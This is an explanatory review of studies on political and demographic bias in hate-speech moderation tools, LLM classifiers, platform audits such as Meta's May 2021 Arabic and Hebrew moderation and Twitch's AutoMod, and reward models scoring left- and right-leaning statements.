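All six systems in the table protected Christians more than "woke people", by 0.03 to 0.40. This is better evidence that a group's protection depends on the tool than that the tools lean to the right, because many Christians are on the left, "woke people" is a label that opponents use more than the people it describes, and rules against hate speech usually cover religion. If a site switched from Mistral's service to OpenAI's, the average score for attacks on "woke people" would fall much more than the average score for attacks on Christians.

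A low score for a hateful sentence suggests a false negative, but the researchers labelled sentences as hateful by template, not individually. One template was "Some [group] are violent", and the groups included Nazis. "Some Nazis are violent" is a true statement that few moderators would remove.

### Cut-offs that vary by group

The four language models gave each sentence a score and a separate verdict. Fasching and Lelkes used these to estimate each model's cut-off for each group, the score at which the model was as likely to flag a sentence as to pass it. Mistral Large had a cut-off of about 0.4 for sentences about Christians or "woke people", 0.5 for Asians and over 0.6 for sentences containing a slur against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a cut-off of practically zero for the most severe anti-Black slur, because they flagged nearly everything that contained it.

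The share of each group's sentences that a system flags matters to users, and it depends on both the scores and the cut-off. A cut-off that varies by group therefore doesn't establish a double standard. If a model scores insults to Christians lower than insults to Asians and also flags them at a lower score, the two differences may cancel out. Conversely, a fixed cut-off can lead to unequal treatment when scores differ between groups. The two moderation services appeared to use one fixed cut-off each, 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral, yet OpenAI's average score for attacks on Christians was almost twice its average for attacks on "woke people".

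### Friendly sentences that tools flag

The positive sentences test for false positives. For groups that the researchers named without a slur, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of Republicans above 0.1 on average, but it did the same for praise of blind people and white-collar workers, so the Republican score alone doesn't indicate a party bias.

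Scores differed most for sentences praising extremists. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02 and 0.03. Sentences praising "alt-right members" scored 0.96 with Mistral's service and zero with GPT-4o. Mistral's scores seem to depend on the group mentioned, and OpenAI's on the sentiment. Which service is wrong depends on the rule being applied. Fasching and Lelkes treat high scores on such sentences as false positives, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would treat the low scores on Klan members as false negatives.

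### Tools that make both errors about the same group

Hartmann and colleagues queried five commercial services between March and August 2024. Their texts came with labels, so they could measure both error rates directly. Two of their four collections show how much the results depend on the service and the kind of abuse. Civil Comments contains long comments whose hostility is mostly open. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains real posts, many of which only imply a stereotype.

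| Service | Civil Comments, false positives | Civil Comments, false negatives | Social Bias Corpus, false positives | Social Bias Corpus, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Google's service was by far the strictest, and it wrongly flagged at least half of the acceptable texts in both collections. Every service missed a larger share of implied abuse than of open abuse, and OpenAI's service and Perspective missed over half of the implied abuse.

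The researchers also compared eight groups that are frequent targets of abuse. The services tended to wrongly flag texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and most often missed attacks on disabled people. Microsoft's also missed many attacks on Asian and Latino people. But performance on the same group could vary widely between services. Using short posts from a third collection, HateXplain, the researchers calculated each group's AUC on an equal mix of texts about that group and texts from the whole collection. OpenAI's service scored between 84% and 95% for every group. Google's scored 83% for LGBTQIA+ people and 31% for Jewish people. A figure below 50% means that acceptable texts usually scored higher than hateful ones, so no threshold could have made the service useful on that mix of texts.

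Their swap test replaced words for a minority with words for the corresponding majority in about 35,000 sentences. Minority words usually raised the score, and words for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service. The exact word mattered here too, as "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 and "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. But words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white".

Swapping the group named in a sentence changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Amazon's service gave higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews than to versions naming the majority group, but the difference disappeared when the sentences were hateful. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an abusive sentence already scores near the top of the scale, so the group's name can add little. A tool that reacts to names will therefore wrongly flag harmless sentences about a group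 without necessarily catching more of the attacks on it.

The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the score to find which words caused the mistakes. "Gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the largest contributors to false positives in OpenAI's service, and "lucky" and "health" were among the largest contributors to false negatives. This explains how both errors can affect the same group. A tool may remove a gay man's description of his own life because it contains the word "gay", but allow a sneer at gay people that uses cheerful words instead.

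Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false positives and 1,086 of the false negatives. Between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives were counter-speech, or posts arguing against hate. Depending on the service, the readers also considered 2% to 13% of the apparent false positives hateful and 7% to 12% of the apparent false negatives harmless, contrary to the labels. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones, but not by enough to explain Google's 58%.

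### Left-leaning and right-leaning comments on Reddit

Few studies in this literature use real comments from both political sides. For *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) collected 1,147 comments from conservative, Democratic and socialist forums on Reddit. Three graduate students labeled each comment as left-leaning or right-leaning and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then ran the comments through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google, Perspective and Clarifai.

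The main fairness measure was demographic parity, which compares the share of each group's comments that a tool flags. Nobody labelled which of the Reddit comments were really unsafe, so the test can't measure error rates or distinguish bias in the tool from one side writing more abuse. A second measure compared only comments that another model had classed as negative about the group they mentioned. This removes some of the difference in content, but it still measures flags rather than errors.

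Both measures also leave out the sign of the difference, so they can't show which side's comments a tool flagged more often. Achara and Chhabra plot the result for political ideology but don't single it out as a problem, as they do sexual orientation, on which all four tools had their largest gaps. OpenAI's tool flagged comments about heterosexual people and comments about other orientations at rates 13 percentage points apart, compared with gaps of 7 points for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 3 for disability.

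A small political gap would also be hard to detect in this sample. If the comments were split evenly between the sides and a tool flagged a fifth of them, a 95% interval would extend nearly 5 points either way.

Google's tool came out as the fairest of the four, close to a baseline that flagged comments at random, but it had the worst record in the tests by Hartmann and colleagues. Both findings can hold because Google's tool flagged far more comments than the others did. When a tool flags most comments from every group, its flag rates can't differ much between groups. Such a tool scores well on demographic parity, as the random baseline does, however many acceptable comments it removes.

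The two studies also reached different results for OpenAI's tool. It had the largest gaps in the parity test, but Hartmann and colleagues found that swapping a group's name affected it least. The swap test better measures how the tool treats a name, because the parity test's comments about gay people may have been more hostile on average than those about heterosexual people. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved Perspective's parity and worsened Google's, so the ranking of tools depends partly on a setting that each platform chooses.

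### Ten targets in a 2026 study

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied political lean and hate-speech detection in the same eight models, four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Anyone can download these models. The detection test used 13,320 English texts, with 666 hateful and 666 acceptable ones for each of ten target groups. For each text, the researchers named the possible target group and asked the model whether the text was hate speech against that group.

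They report precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of hateful texts that the model catches. The false-negative rate is 1 − recall. Because each group had equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts, the false-positive rate follows as well:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The table applies this to eight of the ten groups for two models, the largest Gemma and the second-largest Qwen.

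| Target | Gemma 27B, false negatives | Gemma 27B, false positives | Qwen 14B, false negatives | Qwen 14B, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 4% | 67% | 30% | 30% |
| Jews | 15% | 54% | 48% | 22% |
| Black people | 20% | 63% | 48% | 33% |
| Muslims | 31% | 50% | 62% | 23% |
| White people | 31% | 52% | 56% | 27% |
| Men | 32% | 38% | 50% | 24% |
| Christians | 40% | 25% | 65% | 14% |
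| Women | 41% | 46% | 58% | 29% |

Gemma missed attacks on Christians at ten times the rate it missed attacks on LGBTQ+ people. But it also wrongly flagged two-thirds of the acceptable texts about LGBTQ+ people, compared with a quarter of those about Christians. Its AUC was almost the same for both groups, at 0.74 and 0.75, so the gap comes mainly from Gemma giving higher scores to texts about LGBTQ+ people. A higher threshold for those texts would remove much of the gap.

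For texts about women, Gemma's AUC was only 0.60, so any threshold that caught more of the attacks would also flag many more acceptable texts.

Some comparisons between groups changed with the model. The four larger models missed fewer attacks on Muslims than on Christians, while the four smaller ones missed fewer attacks on Christians. Six of the eight models missed fewer attacks on men than on women, whereas OpenAI's 2023 filter had scored insults to women higher than insults to men. These results may not conflict, because Rozado used identical insults while Debevc and colleagues used real texts, where attacks on women may often be subtler. All these error rates are high for a moderation tool. The models judged texts without a platform's written policy, so the figures are better evidence of differences between groups than of how many mistakes a deployed system would make.

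The study doesn't yet show whether a model's politics affect whom it protects. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on a political questionnaire, but the researchers have left the correlation between lean and detection to a later version of the paper. They did find that giving a model a political persona had a modest effect compared with the effects of the target group and the model's size. With eight models from two families, it may be hard to separate the effect of politics from that of ability, because the larger models both lean further left and tend to detect hate better.

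### Demographic groups and political sides

Results are most consistent for sexual orientation. "Gay people" ranked third of the 78 names in Rozado's chart, and sexual orientation had the highest average score in the test by Fasching and Lelkes. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services gave higher scores to words for LGBTQIA+ people, and seven of the eight models in the 2026 study caught a larger share of attacks on them than on any other group. These studies used different texts and mostly different tools, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of one method. Results for Jews, Muslims, Christians and women vary much more by tool.

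The evidence about political sides is thinner.

| Study | Groups | Left–right comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 78 names | Six pairs of names, as targets | Hate scores for insults |
| *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* | Two parties | Democrat and Republican, as speakers | False positives |
| Fasching and Lelkes | 125 names | Both sides included, but no comparison discussed | Scores and verdicts on hateful, positive and neutral sentences |
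| Hartmann and colleagues | 8 groups | None | Both error rates |
| Achara and Chhabra | Groups in five categories | 1,147 Reddit comments, by speaker | Difference in flag rates, without its direction |
| Debevc and colleagues | 10 groups | None | Both error rates |

The two studies that measured both false positives and false negatives included no political groups. The studies that compared political sides measured only scores, flags or false positives. Two of these show which side was at a disadvantage, and both found it was the right, but the systems they tested are now old.

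The demographic results can't show which political side loses more when tools wrongly flag harmless posts, because the large labelled collections in these studies sort posts by target rather than by speaker. A harmless post flagged for containing the word "gay" may come from a gay user describing a wedding or from a conservative Christian politely objecting to one.

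## What do audits of working platforms show?

Laboratory tests show how a tool scores texts that researchers have prepared. On a working platform, the tool works alongside human reviewers, user reports, lists of banned organisations and account penalties, any of which can make one side's posts more likely to disappear. The best-documented case is Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021.

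### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket attacks by Hamas on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, then recommended that someone with no ties to either side examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022).

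BSR uses "over-enforcement" for wrongful removals and penalties (false positives) and "under-enforcement" for violations that Meta left up or unpunished (false negatives). It found both kinds of error in Arabic and Hebrew, but more over-enforcement per user in Arabic and more under-enforcement in Hebrew. It traced the difference to several parts of the system.

| Part of the system | Arabic | Hebrew |
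|---|---|---|
| Hostile-speech classifier | In use, but probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects | None |
| Human reviewers | May not have understood the dialect of the posts they received | Fluent, but some had left in the weeks before the crisis |
| Rule against praising dangerous organisations | Covered Hamas, which governed Gaza | Civil society groups said that Meta's list left out some violent Israeli groups |

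Neither language had enough reviewers for the crisis, when the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

### How a missing tool causes opposite errors

A classifier checks posts that nobody has reported. Without one, a platform relies mainly on user reports, so it examines far fewer posts of every kind. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 acceptable posts and 500 violations in each of two languages. In one language, it uses a classifier and removes 2% of the acceptable posts and 80% of the violations. In the other, it relies on user reports and removes 0.2% of the acceptable posts and 20% of the violations.

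| | Classifier | User reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed, of 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Violations left up, of 500 | 100 | 400 |

Speakers of the first language have ten times as many acceptable posts removed, while speakers of the second have four times as many violations missed. This can happen without any rule that favours either language. The missed violations harm whoever they target, and BSR found hate speech and incitement on Meta's platforms against Palestinians, Arab Israelis, Jewish Israelis and Jewish communities abroad.

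A Hebrew classifier would have made the treatment of the two languages more alike, but it wouldn't have helped with Palestinian Arabic. The Arabic classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom didn't know the language and culture well enough, so the classifiers probably learned those reviewers' mistakes too. A classifier that misreads a dialect can both flag acceptable posts and miss violating ones, and changing its threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

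Some errors didn't involve a classifier. While copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an employee of one of Meta's contractors added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Users had been using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta's search results stopped showing the hashtag during a crisis in which the mosque was a flashpoint.

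A wrongful removal could also affect a user's later posts. Removals added strikes to an account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. Users who did not appeal kept the strikes even if the removals had been mistakes. A count of the posts Meta wrongly removed therefore understates the harm to the people who wrote them.

The rule on dangerous organisations carried especially heavy penalties, and it made no exception for praising a banned organisation's work as a government. If a resident of Gaza had thanked a Hamas-run ministry for mending a road, the post would have broken the rule. An audit that took the written rule as its standard would count removing the post as correct, so its error rates would not reflect the disadvantage to Palestinians.

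### What the reviewers could measure

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by Meta's decisions, examined individual cases, and saw internal data on human and automated enforcement. It published no error rates because it considered the data too unreliable to disclose in detail. It also had no reference labels for the posts as a whole and no figures for how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules.

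For Arabic, the data indicated more wrongful removals per user. Arabic speakers may each have published more posts about the conflict, which could produce this result even if Meta's false-positive rate were the same for both languages. For Hebrew, Meta had no measure of under-enforcement, so that finding comes from internal documents and interviews. A classifier that covered only one language would be expected to produce errors in these directions, so the direction of both gaps is credible, but their size is unknown.

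BSR called the bias unintentional, meaning that policies that were neutral on their face, or adopted to comply with the law, affected some people differently. US law restricts support for foreign organisations that the government designates as terrorist, and terrorist designations worldwide fall disproportionately on people and groups who identify as Muslim. BSR found no evidence of ethnic or religious hostility in the teams that governed moderation, or of any intention to benefit or harm a group. However, it relied on Meta for much of its information, and a company's staff are less likely to reveal hostility in an interview than to reveal a gap in their software.

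Digital rights groups accepted the findings but doubted that they were new to Meta. In *Meta's Actions "Adversely Impacted" Palestinians' Rights*, its response to the review, Access Now says campaigners had long known about the bias against Palestinian content. If Meta also knew, the bias may have been "unintentional" at first, but that would not explain why it continued.

### What Meta has changed

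The review made 21 recommendations. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), Meta's director of human rights said the company would carry out ten in full and four in part, assess the feasibility of six, and take no further action on one.

Some of Meta's later changes were to its rules. Meta (2024) reported that it had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and had allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections, peace agreements and human rights. It still removed posts with unclear references to the most serious banned events or ideologies, but it stopped giving users a strike for them. Meta also added resources for moderating Hebrew after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

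Twelve organisations replied in October 2024 that this was not enough. In their letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they argued that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and that inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". They described the work on Hebrew classifiers as incomplete, though a year earlier Meta had not listed it among the ten recommendations still outstanding. They also asked for the Hebrew classifier's precision and recall. The letter gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of what critics couldn't check than of whether the gap had closed.

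The next month, Meta introduced a system that identifies an Arabic post's dialect and sends the post to moderators likely to understand it. In its final update, Meta (2025) said it expected the system to reduce errors, but gave no figures from before or after. The system also depends on human moderators, whom Meta has since been replacing with language models.

By June 2025, according to the update, Meta had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. Meta says it had completed four of these before the review appeared, and its definition of "complete" allows for partial implementation. It was still working on another recommendation, to disclose how often governments, including Israel's State Attorney's Office, report posts that are legal but may break the platform's rules. These figures would matter to an audit because one government's reports could direct moderators' attention towards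 one side's posts.

Meta decided not to track how common hate speech is by target group, citing limited resources, so it has no such measure for comparing the amounts of antisemitic and anti-Arab abuse on its platforms. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* criticized the final update for offering too little tangible evidence of progress on many of the recommendations.

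The Oversight Board quotes a 2025 report in which Meta said it was relying more on user reports, and less on proactive detection, for many kinds of violation, including hateful conduct. This wider change may have altered the balance of errors more than any of the measures above. It moves moderation towards the right-hand column of the earlier example, with fewer wrongful removals and more missed abuse. It could also narrow the gap between languages, because it makes less use of the tool that one of them lacked. But organised groups can file reports too, so relying on reports may favour whichever side files more.

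### What EU law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official language of the member states.

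The breakdown by language could reveal a problem like Meta's if the sides of a dispute spoke different official EU languages, such as Hungarian and Romanian. It wouldn't have covered Meta's case, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language. It also can't compare sides that share a language, such as the left and right in France or supporters and opponents of vaccination in Poland, because the figure for each language combines the posts of everyone who writes in it.

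The Act doesn't give a formula for accuracy or error, either. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed, but that share isn't a false-positive rate, depends partly on how many users appeal, and doesn't measure missed violations. Another provision lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, which may be more promising than the published reports for comparing errors by side.

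Figures that compare languages outside the EU are harder to obtain. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta share the results of its accuracy checks in a form that could be compared across languages or regions. Meta replied that it would give accuracy data to the Board in confidence rather than publish it.

### YouTube comments in 2018

Researchers without access to internal data can compare what disappears from a site. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) did this in *Bias Misperceived*, using the YouTube comments they also analysed in the 2020 study described earlier. They report raw removal rates and the rates after matching comments with similar features, including whether fact-checkers had rated the video false.

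| Comments compared | Removed, raw figures | Removed, after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Under right-leaning / left-leaning videos | 4.20% / 2.35% | 2.52% / 2.51% |
| Under videos from extreme / centrist channels | 3.65% / 2.14% | 3.57% / 2.36% |
| Under false / true videos | 3.42% / 1.92% | 3.32% / 1.17% |
| Posted after / before a fact-check | 4.20% / 2.73% | 3.54% / 2.87% |

In the raw figures, comments under right-leaning videos were 79% more likely to disappear than those under left-leaning videos. With controls, that difference was only 0.01 percentage points (interval −0.17 to 0.16), while the other three differences remained. Many of the right-leaning videos came from extreme channels or contained false claims, which helps to explain the raw gap.

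The adjusted result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The comments came from only 258 videos on 91 channels, and comments under the same video are unlikely to be independent. When Jiang and colleagues left out channels close to the political centre, the estimated bias could point in either direction, depending on the cut-off. They also tested what would happen if fact-checkers were highly biased against right-leaning videos, relabelling the videos accordingly. Moderation then appeared biased against the right. The result did not change when they assumed only a slight bias.

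It is also unclear how many of the missing comments YouTube itself removed. Commenters can delete their own comments, and the owner of a video can delete other people's. In the researchers' simulations, the left–right result held even if commenters had deleted half of the missing comments themselves at a uniform rate. The researchers could not rule out that video owners were more likely to delete comments they disagreed with. The study remains a good reason to distrust the raw 79% difference, but it describes a system that is now eight years old.

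### Twitch's automatic filter

Auditors can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending a platform their own texts. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, a live-chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. They opened channels that only they could see, switched on all the discrimination filters at the strictest setting, and sent more than 107,000 messages from four labelled collections.

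| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, real posts | 81% | 9% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written and mostly implicit | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real posts | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod missed most of the hate in every collection. It missed 81% in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, more than any of the five commercial services missed in the laboratory tests, although the two studies may have used different samples and cut-offs for hate. Raising the filter from its lowest active setting to its highest barely changed its performance.

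To find out what triggered AutoMod, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the group names with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. But small changes to the spelling or punctuation of offensive terms could cut the share it caught from 100% to 4%. It also seemed to assess each message in isolation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

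A filter that relies on particular words will also block acceptable uses of them. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive words or phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering sentences. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although the platform's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context. The rate for ordinary chat would be much lower, because the researchers built every sentence around a word likely to trigger the filter. But such sentences may make up much of the chat on streams about disability or racism.

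The audit compared target groups but not political sides. AutoMod blocked a larger share of the hate aimed at men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than of the hate aimed at other groups. Some of these differences may have arisen before the messages reached AutoMod. Many messages, most of which contained slurs, disappeared before reaching it, apparently because Twitch has another, undocumented filter. In one test, 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender disappeared this way. Counting only the messages AutoMod blocked would therefore underestimate how much of this hate Twitch stops.

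The same reliance on words could produce a gap between political sides if one side's abuse tended to contain listed slurs and the other's was more often implied. Testing this would require labelled messages from both sides, which none of the four collections was designed to provide.

### Warnings about fundraising links

Gaps can also arise in checks unrelated to what a text says. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, reports that OpenAI blamed a technical glitch.

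Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) had described how ChatGPT checks links to stop attackers from hiding a user's private data in a web address. Before opening a link automatically, the system looks for that exact address in an index of public pages. If the address isn't there, the system may try another site or show the user a warning, even if the original site is reputable. If the index covered WinRed and ActBlue unequally, ChatGPT could have shown warnings for only one of them. OpenAI's post doesn't mention either platform, so this explanation of the glitch is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, missing data caused false positives here, whereas the missing Hebrew classifier caused false negatives.

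An earlier dispute about the same two platforms may have a different explanation. In 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission asked Google why Gmail was blocking messages from Republican senders while allegedly letting through similar ones supporting Democrats. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reports that experts who track spam attributed the difference to WinRed's bulk email methods, which they considered much more like spam than ActBlue's. If they are right, the difference may come from base rates rather than a side gap.

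## Do reward models favour one side's statements?

Reward models score the answers AI systems give during training, whereas moderation tools judge what people write. If a reward model scores one side's statements higher regardless of their quality, a system trained on its scores may come to favour that side too.

### From preferences to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a language model and change it to output a single number instead of the next word. They then collect prompts with two answers each and have people mark the answer they prefer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula for linking scores to preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

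exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.13 if the chosen answer was 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it was 2 points behind. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty.

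The data record which answer people preferred but not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or to favour one side, the model can learn to reward that trait.

### How a bonus for one side becomes an error

Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 1 point to any answer that leans towards side A. A user asks about rent control, and side A's answer has a quality of 2 while side B's has 2.5. The model scores them 3 and 2.5, so it ranks the worse answer higher.

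| Better answer | Lead in quality | Lead in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side B's | 2 | Side B by 1 | Right |
| Side B's | 0.5 | Side A by 0.5 | Wrong |
| Side A's | 0.5 | Side A by 1.5 | Right |
| Side A's | 2 | Side A by 3 | Right |

Every error goes against side B. If the differences in quality follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the model picks the wrong answer in 38% of the pairs where side B's answer is better and in none of the pairs where side A's is better, for an overall accuracy of 81%. The bonus makes no difference when both answers lean the same way or neither leans, so a benchmark of maths and coding questions would not reveal it.

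A higher average score for side A doesn't prove that the reward model gives that side a bonus, because side A's answers may have been better. This uncertainty affects most of the evidence on political lean in reward models.

### Paired political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three reward models that anyone can download. For the test, they created TwinViews-13k, the paired claims mentioned earlier, by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. For example, one left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and its counterpart is that employers should decide.

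All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. All three were trained on human preferences, which reflect several aims at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truth. The result therefore couldn't show which aim, if any, produced the lean.

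### Reward models trained only on facts

To isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models on pairs in which a true statement took the place of the preferred answer and a false one the place of the rejected answer. One of the true statements was that orangutans are great apes, and one of the false ones was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The researchers used four collections:

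- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, claims about people and things based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written for the study

They trained three sizes of the language model Pythia on each collection, repeating the training five times with different samples of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the left-leaning political statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the first experiment, because the models compared came from one family and were trained on the same facts. But the largest had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

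The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues report a baseline gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements and each topic's difference from that baseline. The gap for a topic is the sum of the two.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Left by 1.37 | Left by 0.07 |
| Animal rights | Left by 1.36 | Left by 0.01 |
| Renewable energy | Left by 0.86 | Left by 0.11 |
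| Labour unions | Left by 0.67 | Left by 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left by 0.54 | Left by 0.12 |
| Death penalty | Left by 0.48 | Right by 0.15 |
| Taxation | Right by 0.13 | Right by 0.03 |

Each reward model has its own scale, so the two columns can be compared on the direction of the gaps but not on their size. Existing models scored the left-leaning statements higher on 14 of the 15 topics, and truth-trained models did so on 10. Judging by the published standard errors, the existing models' result for taxation could be due to chance. The truth-trained models clearly favoured the right-leaning statements only on the death penalty and taxation.

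### Possible explanations for the lean

The truth data might have contained political statements that taught the models a position. Fulay and colleagues searched the data for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the political examples before training. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other collection. They also had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each collection, and it found very little political content. Both searches could have missed some examples, but a few are unlikely to explain a lean that appeared with nearly every collection and model size.

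Another possibility is that one side's statements are more often true. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that honest models must lean left, because people on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. A model that corrects such claims will look biased to the people who believe them.

The topics support this argument only in part. Climate change had the widest gap in the existing models. But in the truth-trained models, where the argument should apply most directly, it came sixth, behind topics including labour unions, LGBTQ+ rights and immigration, which involve many disputes about values. The facts used to train these models, such as facts about orangutans and rivers, don't settle whether the law should require family leave. However, many of the political statements combine a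 value with a factual claim, such as that investing in clean energy will create jobs or, on the other side, that clean energy subsidies distort the market. The models may have been responding partly to the accuracy of such claims, but nobody labelled which ones were true.

Hagendorff also argues that developers train models to prioritise avoiding harm and being fair, values that liberals emphasise, over loyalty, authority and tradition. That could help explain the lean in the existing reward models, but not in those trained only on facts.

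The lean would do harm even if the favoured side's claims really were true more often. Suppose 60% of side A's claims on some topic are true and 40% of side B's are. A model that judged claims only by their side would be right 60% of the time, better than guessing, but it would score every true claim from side B below every false claim from side A. A lean can therefore raise a judge's overall accuracy while skewing its errors against one side.

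The models might also have learned to score statements by their style. False statements in the training data often use words such as "only", "cannot" and "incapable". If right-leaning statements also used them more often, a model could score those statements lower regardless of their content. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and runs of two or three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its political lean resembled that of the larger models, so style is a likely explanation there. On the other three collections, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs. This is good evidence against particular words or phrases as the explanation, but a classifier this simple would miss differences in tone or in the quality of an argument.

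The political statements themselves may also have been unequal. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model classify them all, it gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. The researchers noticed that some right-leaning statements expressed conservative ideas in the other side's style. GPT-3.5 may have written more naturally for the left, and the researchers acknowledge they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style. They checked that each statement matched its political label, but did not have people from both sides rate how strong the statements were.

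### A score gap is not an error rate

Fulay and colleagues measured how reward models score opinions, not how often the models make errors. There is no reference label for whether a statement for or against compulsory family leave deserves the higher score, and the sides may not agree on a standard for deciding. The results suggest that when two answers are otherwise equally good, the left-leaning one will tend to score higher. They don't show how often a worse left-leaning answer outscores a better right-leaning one, or the reverse.

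Measuring that would require pairs of answers in which one is better by an agreed standard. Auditors could then compare how often the model picks the worse answer when the better one leans left with how often it does so when the better one leans right.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with people's opinions. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every answer, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population divided between the answers. The model's similarity to a group of respondents is 1 if the two sets of percentages are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

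The level of agreement depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties, although there were only a handful of parties. Agreement was highest for people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000, or who identified with a party other than the main ones, also ranked high. Groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

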